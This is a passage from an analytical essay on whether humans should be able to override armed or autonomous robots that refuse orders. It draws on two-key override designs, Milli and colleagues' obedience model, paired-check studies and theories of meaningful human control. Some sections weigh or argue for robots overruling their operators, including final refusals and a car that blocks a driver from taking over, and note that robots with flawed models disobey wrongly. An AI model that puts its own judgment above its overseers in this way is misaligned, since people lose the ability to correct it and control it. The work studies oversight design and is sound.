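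Leaving out the override also protects against a gradual loosening of standards. Walzer, as Arkin and colleagues summarise him, describes how the laws of war erode when a cause seems so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less. An army might introduce an override for rare emergencies and find a year later that its officers use it every week. Without an override, this can't happen during missions, although someone could still loosen the robot's rules between them.

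The weakness of this position is that inaction is not always safe. A guide dog that freezes halfway across a road endangers its owner, as does a car that stops on a level crossing. German lawmakers had to define a safe stop. The government's first definition mentioned only other road users and third parties, and the Bundestag added the people inside the vehicle. If a drone is protecting a patrol, any form of inaction may be dangerous.

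A second group of arguments supports keeping the override only for extreme emergencies, such as Walzer's "imminent catastrophe". Even then, Arkin and colleagues would have the robot itself follow the laws of war whatever the consequences, and only humans could make an exception.

Walzer thinks that victims keep their rights even in an emergency. In a passage that Arkin and colleagues quote, he writes that these rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden". The leader therefore still carries guilt. This is a good reason to keep the decision away from the robot, which cannot feel guilty or answer for what it does. The social scientist Perri 6 had assumed that armed machines might set aside their own rules in certain emergencies. Arkin and colleagues reject this because it leaves open who would be responsible.

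On this view, keeping a rule can have terrible consequences, but the rule is still not optional. This fits a two-key override badly. Arkin and colleagues say that the choice belongs to a human commander or statesman, yet their key-holders are ideally the robot's operator and the operator's immediate superior. Two people at that level will rarely know enough to judge that a catastrophe is imminent, and a hundred fighters leaving a cemetery would not be one. Key-holders who applied the test honestly would hardly ever use the override.

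An emergency is also easy to claim. A robot taxi cannot verify that its passenger is really trying to reach a hospital, and people in a hurry tend to exaggerate. The same problem applies to the refusals that Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override only in an emergency.

More importantly, an emergency test does nothing about false refusals. The commander who thinks the map is wrong claims that there is no cemetery, so he is not asking to break any rule or claiming that an emergency justifies breaking one.

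Those who would generally give people the last word start from cases like his, in which a person knows something that the people who wrote the rules did not. They can add that a mistake in the rules will make every robot with the same software refuse the same lawful order, whereas one stubborn soldier affects only one unit.

All of this is true, but it does not show that people are usually right when they disagree with a robot. People also give bad orders, because they are tired or angry or have misread a screen. A robot designed to refuse bad orders is useful only if it is sometimes right to refuse.

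### When a disobedient robot does better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to study when a robot should disobey orders. In each round, a human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The human sometimes makes mistakes, though serious ones are less likely than small ones.

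Each possible action has features, such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes. The human gives each feature a weight, and the value of an action is the weighted sum:

Value of action *a* = θ · φ(*a*)

Here φ(*a*) is the list of the action's features and θ is the list of weights. The probability that the human orders an action is proportional to exp(value / β), where β measures how erratic the human is. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, she orders at random.

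The robot does not know θ and has to estimate it from the orders it receives. If someone chooses the quiet route nine times out of ten, the robot can infer that she dislikes noise and may treat the tenth order as a slip. Milli and colleagues measure the benefit of letting it do so with what they call the autonomy advantage:

Autonomy advantage = the average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

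An obedient robot always scores zero because it does what the human orders, so any robot that scores higher must sometimes disobey. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of her past orders, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot. It does better unless the human always gives the best order. The more erratic she is, the more the robot eventually gains, although it takes longer to learn what she wants because it learns less from each order.

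This result depends on the robot's model including everything the human cares about. Suppose a hospital delivery robot considers time and battery use but not noise, and a nurse keeps ordering it to take the long way round to avoid waking patients. The robot may treat her order as a mistake and take the short route past the ward, or it may conclude that she likes slow deliveries and deliver slowly when she needs something urgently. Either way, she would be better off with a robot that obeyed her.

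Milli and colleagues found this reversal in simulations where the robot had ten possible actions. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than obedient robots. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, because a robot that can account for an order in more ways is less likely to treat it as a mistake. They still did better than blindly obedient robots.

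Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and, for each one, works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it often finds that it would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

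That gives some support to people who want the final say over a robot with a crude model. The cemetery drone has a map and a list of rules, and may have no information about the other things that make an attack right or wrong. But the model behind this result includes only one human, whose preferences define a good outcome, and it leaves out bystanders and the law. It therefore helps with mistaken orders but not with wicked ones. If a commander sincerely wanted to kill a wounded prisoner, the model would count obedience as a success.

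The human in Milli and colleagues' model has no chance to reply when the robot disobeys. They do not study overrides, but their reasoning suggests why one could be useful. A repeated order is less likely to be a slip than a first order, and so is better evidence of what the person wants, provided that the person has actually read the robot's objection.

### What is the person claiming?

A designer could decide which refusals people can override by asking what the person who disagrees with the robot is claiming. The commander with the newer map claims that the robot has a fact wrong. This is the strongest case for an override, and a narrow one would be enough. The officers could correct the location of the graves and let the governor check the shot again under all its rules. The supervisor at the stuck traffic light accepts the facts but claims that the rule serves no purpose here. A person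 should be able to release the vehicle then if nobody is in danger, as German law allows.

An officer who admits that there are mourners among the graves and still wants to fire has a much weaker claim to an override. Only the kind of catastrophe Walzer describes could excuse firing, and two junior officers should not be the ones to declare it. For refusals that protect civilians, leaving out the override seems better, even though this will occasionally lead to a worse outcome.

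People can lie about which claim they are making. An officer who wants to hit the mourners can say that they are fighters, just as the contractor can say that the neighbour agreed to give up a plank. A robot that never knowingly attacks civilians can still end up attacking them if it takes its users' word for who is a civilian. The designer could require fresh evidence for every correction, such as a new image or a dated map, but a robot that misread the first image may misread the next one too. So another person would have to check the claim, which is a better reason for a second key than wanting two signatures on the order.

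## Does a second key lead to better decisions?

The second key-holder can check the first one's claim only by judging it separately. How much this helps depends on how often each person is wrong and how often both are wrong about the same request.

### The arithmetic of two keys

Suppose officers ask to override a robot's refusal 100 times. The override is justified in 30 cases, where the robot was wrong to refuse, and unjustified in the other 70. Each key-holder approves 90% of the justified requests and 20% of the unjustified ones. These numbers are invented, but a key-holder with these approval rates would be fairly good at telling justified requests from unjustified ones.

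With one key, 27 justified and 14 unjustified overrides go ahead. If two people must agree and they judge independently, the chance that both approve a justified request is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For an unjustified request it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. So 24.3 justified and 2.8 unjustified overrides go ahead on average.

Two officers working on the same mission will rarely judge independently. Statisticians describe how far two judgments move together with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two people always agree. If each person approves a given kind of request with probability *p*, then:

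Chance that both approve = *p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both approve is 12% for an unjustified request (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16) and 85.5% for a justified one (0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09).

| | Justified overrides that go ahead (out of 30) | Unjustified overrides that go ahead (out of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 27 | 14 |
| Two keys, independent judgments | 24.3 | 2.8 |
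| Two keys, correlation of 0.5 | 25.7 | 8.4 |
| Two keys, people who always agree | 27 | 14 |

The benefit of a second key depends mostly on whether the two officers judge independently. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the second officer stops only half as many bad overrides as an independent one would. Once the first officer has approved an unjustified request, the chance that the second will also approve it is 60% instead of 20%. If the two always agree, the second key only adds a delay.

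A second key also blocks some overrides that should go ahead. An independent second person stops 11.2 unjustified overrides and 2.7 justified ones, a ratio of about four to one. Correlation between the two people's judgments lowers both numbers but doesn't change the ratio. On these figures, a second key is worth having unless blocking a justified override is more than about four times as bad as allowing an unjustified one, which is probably not the case for most strikes.

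The ratio of bad to good overrides stopped changes with how often the robot is right. If 90 of the 100 requests were justified, an independent second key would stop 1.6 bad overrides and 8.1 good ones. An army whose robot was wrong that often should fix the robot before debating whether to require a second key.

### Who should hold the second key?

Arkin and colleagues prefer to give the two keys to the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The superior is easy to reach, knows the mission and has the authority to decide. But the two are likely to make the same mistakes, because they have probably read the same briefing, they watch the same video, and both want the mission to succeed. The superior may even have given the order that the robot refused, and so have already decided that it should be carried out. To block the override, the operator would then have to refuse the person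 who evaluates their performance.

A second opinion isn't independent just because a more senior person gives it. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the lead pilot was a captain, and his wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded a fighter squadron. The Human Diver's *We see what we think we’re looking for* describes how the lead pilot passed the helicopters, flying 360 knots faster than they were, and called them Hinds (a Soviet-made attack helicopter). He changed his mind, changed it back, and pulled up to check his recognition diagrams. The wingman then flew past at the same speed and confirmed his identification.

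The wingman had heard the lead pilot's identification before he looked, and his own view was similarly brief. Neither pilot knew that friendly helicopters were flying in the area, and their electronic equipment had not identified the helicopters as friendly. This is a clear case of a second check repeating the first, though one accident can't show how often that happens.

A legal adviser, whom Arkin's design only notifies afterwards, could judge whether the rule about cultural property covers a disused cemetery, but would have no special ability to tell whether the drone's map is out of date. An image analyst with a separate source of pictures would be better at that. The right second key-holder therefore depends on what the first one is claiming, and a system could choose the person accordingly.

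Someone outside the chain of command would have less reason to please the officer who wants the strike, but also knows less about the mission and may turn down more justified requests. Suppose the outsider judges independently and approves 20% of the unjustified requests, as before, but only 75% of the justified ones. Together, the operator and the outsider would let through about 20.3 justified overrides and 2.8 unjustified ones. Compared with a superior whose judgment correlates with the operator's at 0.5, the outsider stops 5.6 more unjustified overrides and 5.4 more justified ones. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for most strikes if there is time to reach the outsider.

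A second key also prevents fewer bad overrides if the operator can choose whom to ask. If three people can hold the second key and the operator may ask them in turn until one agrees, there is a 49% chance that at least one will approve an unjustified request, even if all three judge independently. The number of bad overrides rises from 2.8 to 6.8. A refusal by one key-holder should therefore end the request, or at least appear on the next person's screen.

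The EU's AI Act requires two separate judgments for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule concerns accepting a machine's conclusion, whereas an override rejects one. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border guards are among the most likely users of such software.

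An amending law has also postponed the rule for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Act excludes purely military systems, so it would not govern the drone. If an army adopted the same principle, two people would have to confirm the drone's identification of a target before any attack, including attacks the drone had not refused to carry out.

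The article says "separately", but it does not require the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer, or the two people to come from different parts of an organisation. A designer could easily add the first requirement by having the system record each key-holder's decision before either can see the other's.

### Do pairs catch more mistakes?

Aviation researchers have tested whether two people notice a machine's errors more often than one person does. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its instructions when they were wrong.

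Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment of the same design in detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft by keeping a marker on a moving target, reporting waypoints and responding when a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid was not perfect but that the gauges and the map were always right. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the display and worked through multiplication problems.

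The aid failed to announce six events, and the participants missed an average of 1.85 of them. It also gave six wrong instructions, and the participants followed an average of 3.25. Neither having a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made a significant difference to either number. Teaching people about these specific errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 with ordinary training, but it did not help them notice the events that the aid had missed.

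The pilot in this experiment could act without the co-pilot's agreement, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to speak up, whereas a second key-holder can block an override by doing nothing. The students also erred by trusting the machine too much, but the main worry about overrides is an officer who trusts it too little and wrongly forces a strike. If the result does carry over, it suggests that two officers may be no better than one at noticing a false refusal. It also gives some reason to doubt that a warning with a box to tick will make the key-holders check anything.

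One explanation is that people try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people shared the monitoring of an automated system. Those who did not expect feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even with their results combined, the teams did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the team had an advantage. Designers can use this finding, because an override log could easily show how each key-holder's past decisions turned out. Recording only that "the command team" approved a strike would not have the same effect.

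Hospitals have much more experience with paired checks. Many require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, examines why nurses skip the second check and what makes them do it more often. It also summarises the evidence on whether double-checking works, which is thin. An earlier review it cites found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

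*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a fall of 29%. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a similar benefit, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. In the invented example above, an independent second key cuts bad overrides by 80%, and one with a correlation of 0.5 cuts them by 40%. Giving medicines is a different task, so the comparison is rough, but the hospital results look closer to the correlated case, where two people tend to make the same mistakes.

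Observations on the wards suggest that this is because nurses often do what researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse gives the other the answer and asks for confirmation. Zhao and colleagues describe an Australian study in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were independent. The primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where a rule required two nurses to sign, and primed checking developed as a way to satisfy it. One nurse saw little point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed: "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, staff spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight problems but completed a median of only one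 of the seven steps in the double-check.

Boredom should be less of a problem for key-holders than for nurses, who give medicines all day, because an officer might override a robot only once a year. But Zhao and colleagues also list interruptions, time pressure and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons for skipped checks, and note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. A missile crew or a drone unit under attack would face all of these problems. Two officers looking at a disputed target also have no reference like the written prescription that nurses can compare with the label on a syringe.

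### When a second person makes things worse

The arithmetic assumes that adding a second person doesn't change the first person's judgment. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged a similar assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that adding guards to nuclear facilities can make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan explains the three mechanisms Sagan proposed in *How a System Backfires*.

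A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats every safeguard at once. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose them all, but more likely to have one catch fire and destroy the plane. For two key-holders, the obvious common-mode error is an out-of-date map they both trust. Social shirking happens when people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they feel protected. An operator who would have rejected a doubtful request might pass it on for the superior to sort out, and the superior might assume the operator had already done so.

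Ghaffarzadegan built these ideas into a simulation of a guard force that keeps growing until people feel secure. In it, common-mode errors could make the extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the problem worse. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to a common-mode error but did not cause a failure by itself. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and there were no data on real guards to test the model against.

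Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, raises the same objection to Sagan. In Sagan's illustrative model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn points out that there is no public data on how strong the effect is. If each added guard reduced the others' effectiveness by only a twentieth, the force would quickly become almost 100% effective and stay that way.

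Sagan's own figures also support a second key more than his conclusion might suggest. Two guards would each be 60% effective, and if they worked independently, at least one would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 75% for a guard working alone. The third guard would add nothing. In the earlier example, each key-holder would have to approve about 45% of the unjustified requests, rather than 20%, before two independent people let through as many bad overrides as one careful person. Key-holders could become that careless, but an army that checked would probably notice.

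American nuclear facilities already stage mock attacks to test their guards, and Bunn proposes using those tests to find out how the size of a guard force affects its performance. An army could similarly send key-holders staged override requests during exercises, some justified and some not, and record what each person approved in order to measure *p* and ρ. The results would probably look somewhat better than real performance because people know when they are in a test, as Bunn says of the mock attacks.

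A second key is supposed to stop dishonest officers as well as honest mistakes, as the two-person rule does for nuclear weapons. In laboratory games about bribery, economists have tested a version of this idea called the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to look at each decision. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the briber's side to decide together. This had no effect when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Schickora, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that the principle increased corruption. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which it led to more corruption and one in which it led to less.

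The players in these games stood to gain money from a corrupt deal. Officers usually get no payment for a strike, but they may still share a motive. If both have just lost friends to the fighters on the screen, the second key-holder may encourage the first instead of restraining him. This is less of a problem for the nuclear rule, because if one crew member wants to launch without an order, the other probably doesn't. It is much easier to imagine two members of the same unit wanting to hit the same target, which is another reason to give one of the keys to someone outside the unit.

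### A prescribing system that refused orders

The closest thing to a trial of a machine that refuses orders comes from two hospitals in Philadelphia. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues programmed a prescribing system to block clinicians from combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Normally, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn against the combination, but some clinicians kept prescribing it.

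The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the new system or to the usual phone call. If a clinician in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the system blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy, which brought in a second person, or by acting alone and entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the second route for only seven alerts in the whole study, even though anyone could have entered that reason to avoid a phone call. Strom and Schinnar call the alert "nearly hard-stop" because it was much harder to get past than an ordinary warning, which clinicians tend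 to ignore.

The block had a large effect. The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group with the block, 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded. In the other group, the system silently recorded 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, and only 13.5% met the same standard. The difference was greatest in the first three months and then shrank, but it had not disappeared by the end.

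But the block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether leaving half the clinicians without it was ethical.

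The trial shows that a machine can be right in general to refuse a type of order and still hurt people in the cases where it is wrong, even when there is a way around the refusal. Strom and Schinnar do not claim that the block did more harm than good. They could not tell without counting the patients who bled because they received both drugs, and they had not done that.

Both groups in the study could talk to a pharmacist, and the main difference was whether the order went through before the conversation or had to wait for it, so the study did not test one key against two. A clinician also has days to notice a missing drug, while the officers in the cemetery case may have minutes. But the comparison is close in other ways, since the machine refused because of a rule and a person who disagreed had to go to some trouble to overrule it.

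The delays also point to a weakness in the arithmetic, which starts with 100 override requests. A clinician who accepts a mistaken refusal and never calls the pharmacy makes no request, so the patient who goes without treatment is missing from the table. Requiring a second key could discourage justified requests in the same way, especially if the second person is hard to reach or likely to be annoyed. To find these cases, an army would have to review the refusals that nobody challenged as well as its overrides.

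## Does an override keep people in meaningful control?

Even if an army chooses its key-holders well and reviews every refusal, its officers might have little control over the robot, because they see the target only through its cameras and other people wrote its rules long before the mission. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for meaningful human control, starting from the point that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every shot without deciding whether to fire, and someone who decides carefully may still not understand what the machine can do.

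### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their view, people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to, so her behaviour does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person's behaviour does respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's.

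Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their first condition tracking. A system meets it if its behaviour would change when the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts changed. Their example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. The software was tracking the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

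The cemetery drone can fail in a similar way. It holds fire because its map shows graves, and it would still hold fire if someone had moved the graves years ago and nobody had corrected the map. It tracks the map rather than the graves, so its refusals are right only while the map is accurate.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. None of them meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control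 as reason-responsiveness*, describe the same problem in partly automated cars, when a manufacturer that knows the car's limits gets drivers to accept all responsibility in the terms and conditions.

A two-key override could easily produce this split, since Arkin's design requires the operator, but not the superior, to read the robot's objection. If the operator regards the decision as the superior's, the log may contain two signatures even though neither signer meets the tracing condition.

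### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons a system tracks to belong to designers, programmers or legislators, not only to its operator, and they leave open which of these people matter in a given case. They also hold that a person can control a system while using it wrongly. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, they argue that the weapon is under her control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

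In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) disagrees about which reasons a system should track. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that meaningful control requires a system to track normative reasons, since theories of personal responsibility also depend on people's ability to respond to good reasons.

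If the commander wants to fire because he believes the map is wrong, but the graves are there, an obedient drone follows his motivating reason despite the fact that counts against firing. On Veluwenkamp's account, control requires the drone to refuse. A commander who forces the shot anyway may still be to blame, because he could have responded to the facts himself.

Veluwenkamp's version seems better suited to robots that refuse orders, but it is harder to build. A drone gets its information only from sensors, a map and what people tell it, so a designer who wants it to track the facts still has to decide whether it should rely on the map or the commander when they disagree.

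### Three robots

The two conditions give different results for a robot that always obeys, one that refuses but can be overridden, and one whose refusals are final.

| Robot | Whose reasons does it track? | Who could meet the tracing condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | Those of whoever gives the order | The operator, if they understand the robot and the target |
| Refuses, with an override | Those of the people who made the rules, until the key-holders replace them with their own | The rule-makers for the refusal, and a key-holder who has understood the objection for the forced act |
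| Refuses, with no override | Those of the people who made the rules | The rule-makers, and the commander who chose to send it |

An obedient robot gives the most control to an operator who gives the right order. But it does what the order says, even when that isn't what the operator is trying to achieve. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action, such as an intention to turn right, from distal ones, such as a plan to get home safely. Suppose an officer defending a town types the grid reference of the town's school by mistake. The officer has a proximal intention to fire at those coordinates and a distal plan to defend the town. A robot that refuses the order goes against the intention but serves the plan.

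When the officer does mean to hit the school, a refusal transfers control from him to the people who made the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that people who never touch the machine can have control over it, including policy-makers and society as a whole. By that standard, a public that has banned attacks on schools has more control over a drone that nobody can order to attack one than over a drone that accepts such orders. The German rule for driverless vehicles similarly transfers control over a dangerous manoeuvre from the supervisor to parliament.

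But this is only true of correct refusals. Legislators who protected cemeteries did not intend to protect an empty field that an old map labels a cemetery. If the drone refuses to fire there, the commander loses control of the strike and nobody else gains it. An override that corrects the map would serve both the legislators' reasons and the commander's.

An override can raise or lower human control, depending on what the key-holders use it for. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on robot swarms in emergencies, treats meaningful control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, from design and training to deployment and review. It adds that meaningful control does not imply that human judgment is always better than the machine's. Officers who used an override to force a strike on mourners would exercise control themselves but prevent everyone else from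 exercising it.

### The last word

If the override always works, a refusal only delays someone who is determined to do wrong and has both keys. If it can fail, the final decision belongs to the people who designed the robot. Designers cannot avoid this choice by adding more warnings, because for any particular order, the key-holders either can or cannot make the robot carry it out.

Slavkovik and colleagues show how far the second option could go with the example of a driverless car that stops letting people drive at night because too many accidents have happened after they took the wheel. The car is then refusing the override itself. That restriction may be justified for drivers in general, but a sober, experienced driver who sees the car heading for a flooded road would have no way to take over.

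People who favour an override can reply that most wrongs don't come from determined wrongdoers. The order to kill the wounded man in the Apache video, for example, came in the middle of an attack. A few minutes' delay might be enough for the person who gave it to reconsider, or for someone else to hear about it. Requiring a second person also forces a wrongdoer to find an accomplice, although the evidence on paired checks suggests that a close colleague may simply agree.

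A record works differently, by removing excuses. An officer who has ticked a box saying that a hospital is within range of the blast cannot later claim that nobody knew. For officers who expect an honest review, that may be a strong reason not to turn the key. The record will deter them much less if the people who receive it wanted the strike, and not at all if those people ordered it.

These replies are plausible, but nobody has tested them with armed robots. They also offer little protection against an organised atrocity, where it would be easy to find two willing officers and a friendly reviewer. Removing the override would help more in that case, but not completely, because a government that controls its army can have someone rewrite the robot's rules or send soldiers who do not refuse.

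Designers can allow overrides for some refusals and not others. They could let people override a refusal that rests on a disputed fact but not one that protects civilians. A refusal that protects civilians would still be under human control, because people made the law it is based on.

### What an override needs in practice

An override must not depend on the software that is refusing the order, or it may fail when officers need it. In Arkin's design, the ethical governor cannot block an override, but the responsibility advisor has to validate the key-holders' codes. If the advisor crashes or wrongly rejects a code, the officers cannot override the refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues propose two channels, one for the machine to give its reasons and another for the user to give authorisation and accept liability. It would make sense to run the second on separate hardware, so that a fault in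 the first cannot disable it.

An attacker could also use an override to get around a robot's rules. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), the roboticist Alan Winfield describes an experiment in which his colleague Dieter Vanderelst programmed one small humanoid robot to help another, which stood in for a human. The helpful robot picked the actions with the best outcomes for the "human". Reversing the sign of one value made it aggressive, so that it picked the actions with the worst outcomes.

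Winfield concludes that robots should have no ethics settings that users or support engineers can change, and he doubts that even fixed rules would be safe from hackers. A positive override is meant for one decision, so it is not quite a setting, but it carries the same risk if someone steals the codes. As one defence, he considers having the robot verify its ethical rules with a secure server and run without them if that fails. This would be a terrible default for an armed drone, which should hold fire if verification fails, because otherwise an enemy could disable its ethical rules by jamming the connection.

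The radio link has to carry up-to-date information about the target as well as the codes. A weak connection might pass a short message but not live video, so two officers could authorise a strike on a place they can no longer see. The system should refuse an override if the key-holders' picture of the target is too old, even if their codes are valid.

The people deciding whether to override also need enough time. If the fighters will leave the cemetery in two minutes, and it takes one minute to read the objection and another to reach the superior, nobody has time to check the map. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft systems that steer planes away from each other. Pilots can override these systems, but the usual policy is to defer to the systems in a split-second emergency, when there is no time to work out whether the pilot or the system is right.

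Control then depends on what people did earlier. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check beforehand, or have someone check for them, whether the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. A drone crew could run a rehearsal in which the robot refuses a dummy order and the officers time the override. If it takes six minutes and their targets usually move after three, they should plan as though they had no override.

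Finally, people have to be able to check the explanation. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis, and that a refusal on legal or ethical grounds should identify both the norm and the reasons for it. "Cultural property: do not fire" is not much use to an officer who thinks the map is wrong. She needs to know which map the drone used, how old it is, and how far the fighters are from the nearest grave according to that map, so that she can check these details against another source.

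Arkin and colleagues hope to make such checks possible by writing the governor's rules in an explicit form that people can inspect, and by keeping learning from changing them during a mission. This would help with tracing, because what officers learned about the rules in the briefing would remain true. But the governor applies those rules to information about the target from other software. If a learned image classifier is used to identify fighters, officers can read the rule and still not know whether the classifier has made the husky mistake.

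### A robot out of radio contact

An underwater robot may spend days out of contact with its operators, who cannot override its refusals or stop it during that time. Whether the robot can still be under meaningful control depends on how close to the action human control has to be.

The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, which would rule these robots out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with Roorda's view that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they send the weapon out. They agree with Roorda that control does not have to be close in time or space, but doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough for the procedure to give them sufficient control. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for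 the former Yugoslavia, lists what a general would need to consider, including how well the weapon can follow the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it immediately, which they cannot do if the link is down.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in more detail what people can do beforehand. They discuss software agents, such as one that manages a researcher's email. She cannot approve every message without losing the agent's benefit, and if she only looks at overall patterns, she may notice a problem too late. Instead, she sets rules, values and "escalation conditions" in advance, and the agent hands the decision back to her when one of those conditions arises. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and improves the instructions.

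Baum and colleagues build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automation, which divides the work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. A broken link prevents monitoring and intervening but not the rest. This loss matters because Baum and colleagues intend advance instructions to complement intervention, and an escalation condition is useless if the robot cannot reach anyone. The robot's designers have to give it a default for that case. For an armed robot, the default should usually be to hold fire and move to where the link works, which makes every refusal final until the robot reconnects.

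Commanders have long sent soldiers on missions out of contact, but they can ask a soldier whether he understands why an order matters and rely on years of shared training to fill in what it leaves out. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent offers no such assurance, so people have to spell out the wider purposes that a human would pick up from experience. That is difficult, because few commanders could list everything they would want a soldier to notice in a cemetery.

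Officers who already know that the map is wrong could correct it before launch. An advance override to ignore cemeteries would be much worse, because nobody would know who might be in one when the robot arrived.

Limiting where the robot goes may improve control more than either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Militaries already use a version of this called the "kill box", an area within which a system may use its weapons. Arkin and colleagues would require people to confirm its boundaries before the mission. A robot hunting mines in a closed stretch of sea could probably meet both conditions without a link, but it is hard to see how one flying over a town could, since a street can fill with children in a minute.

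### The Off-Switch Game

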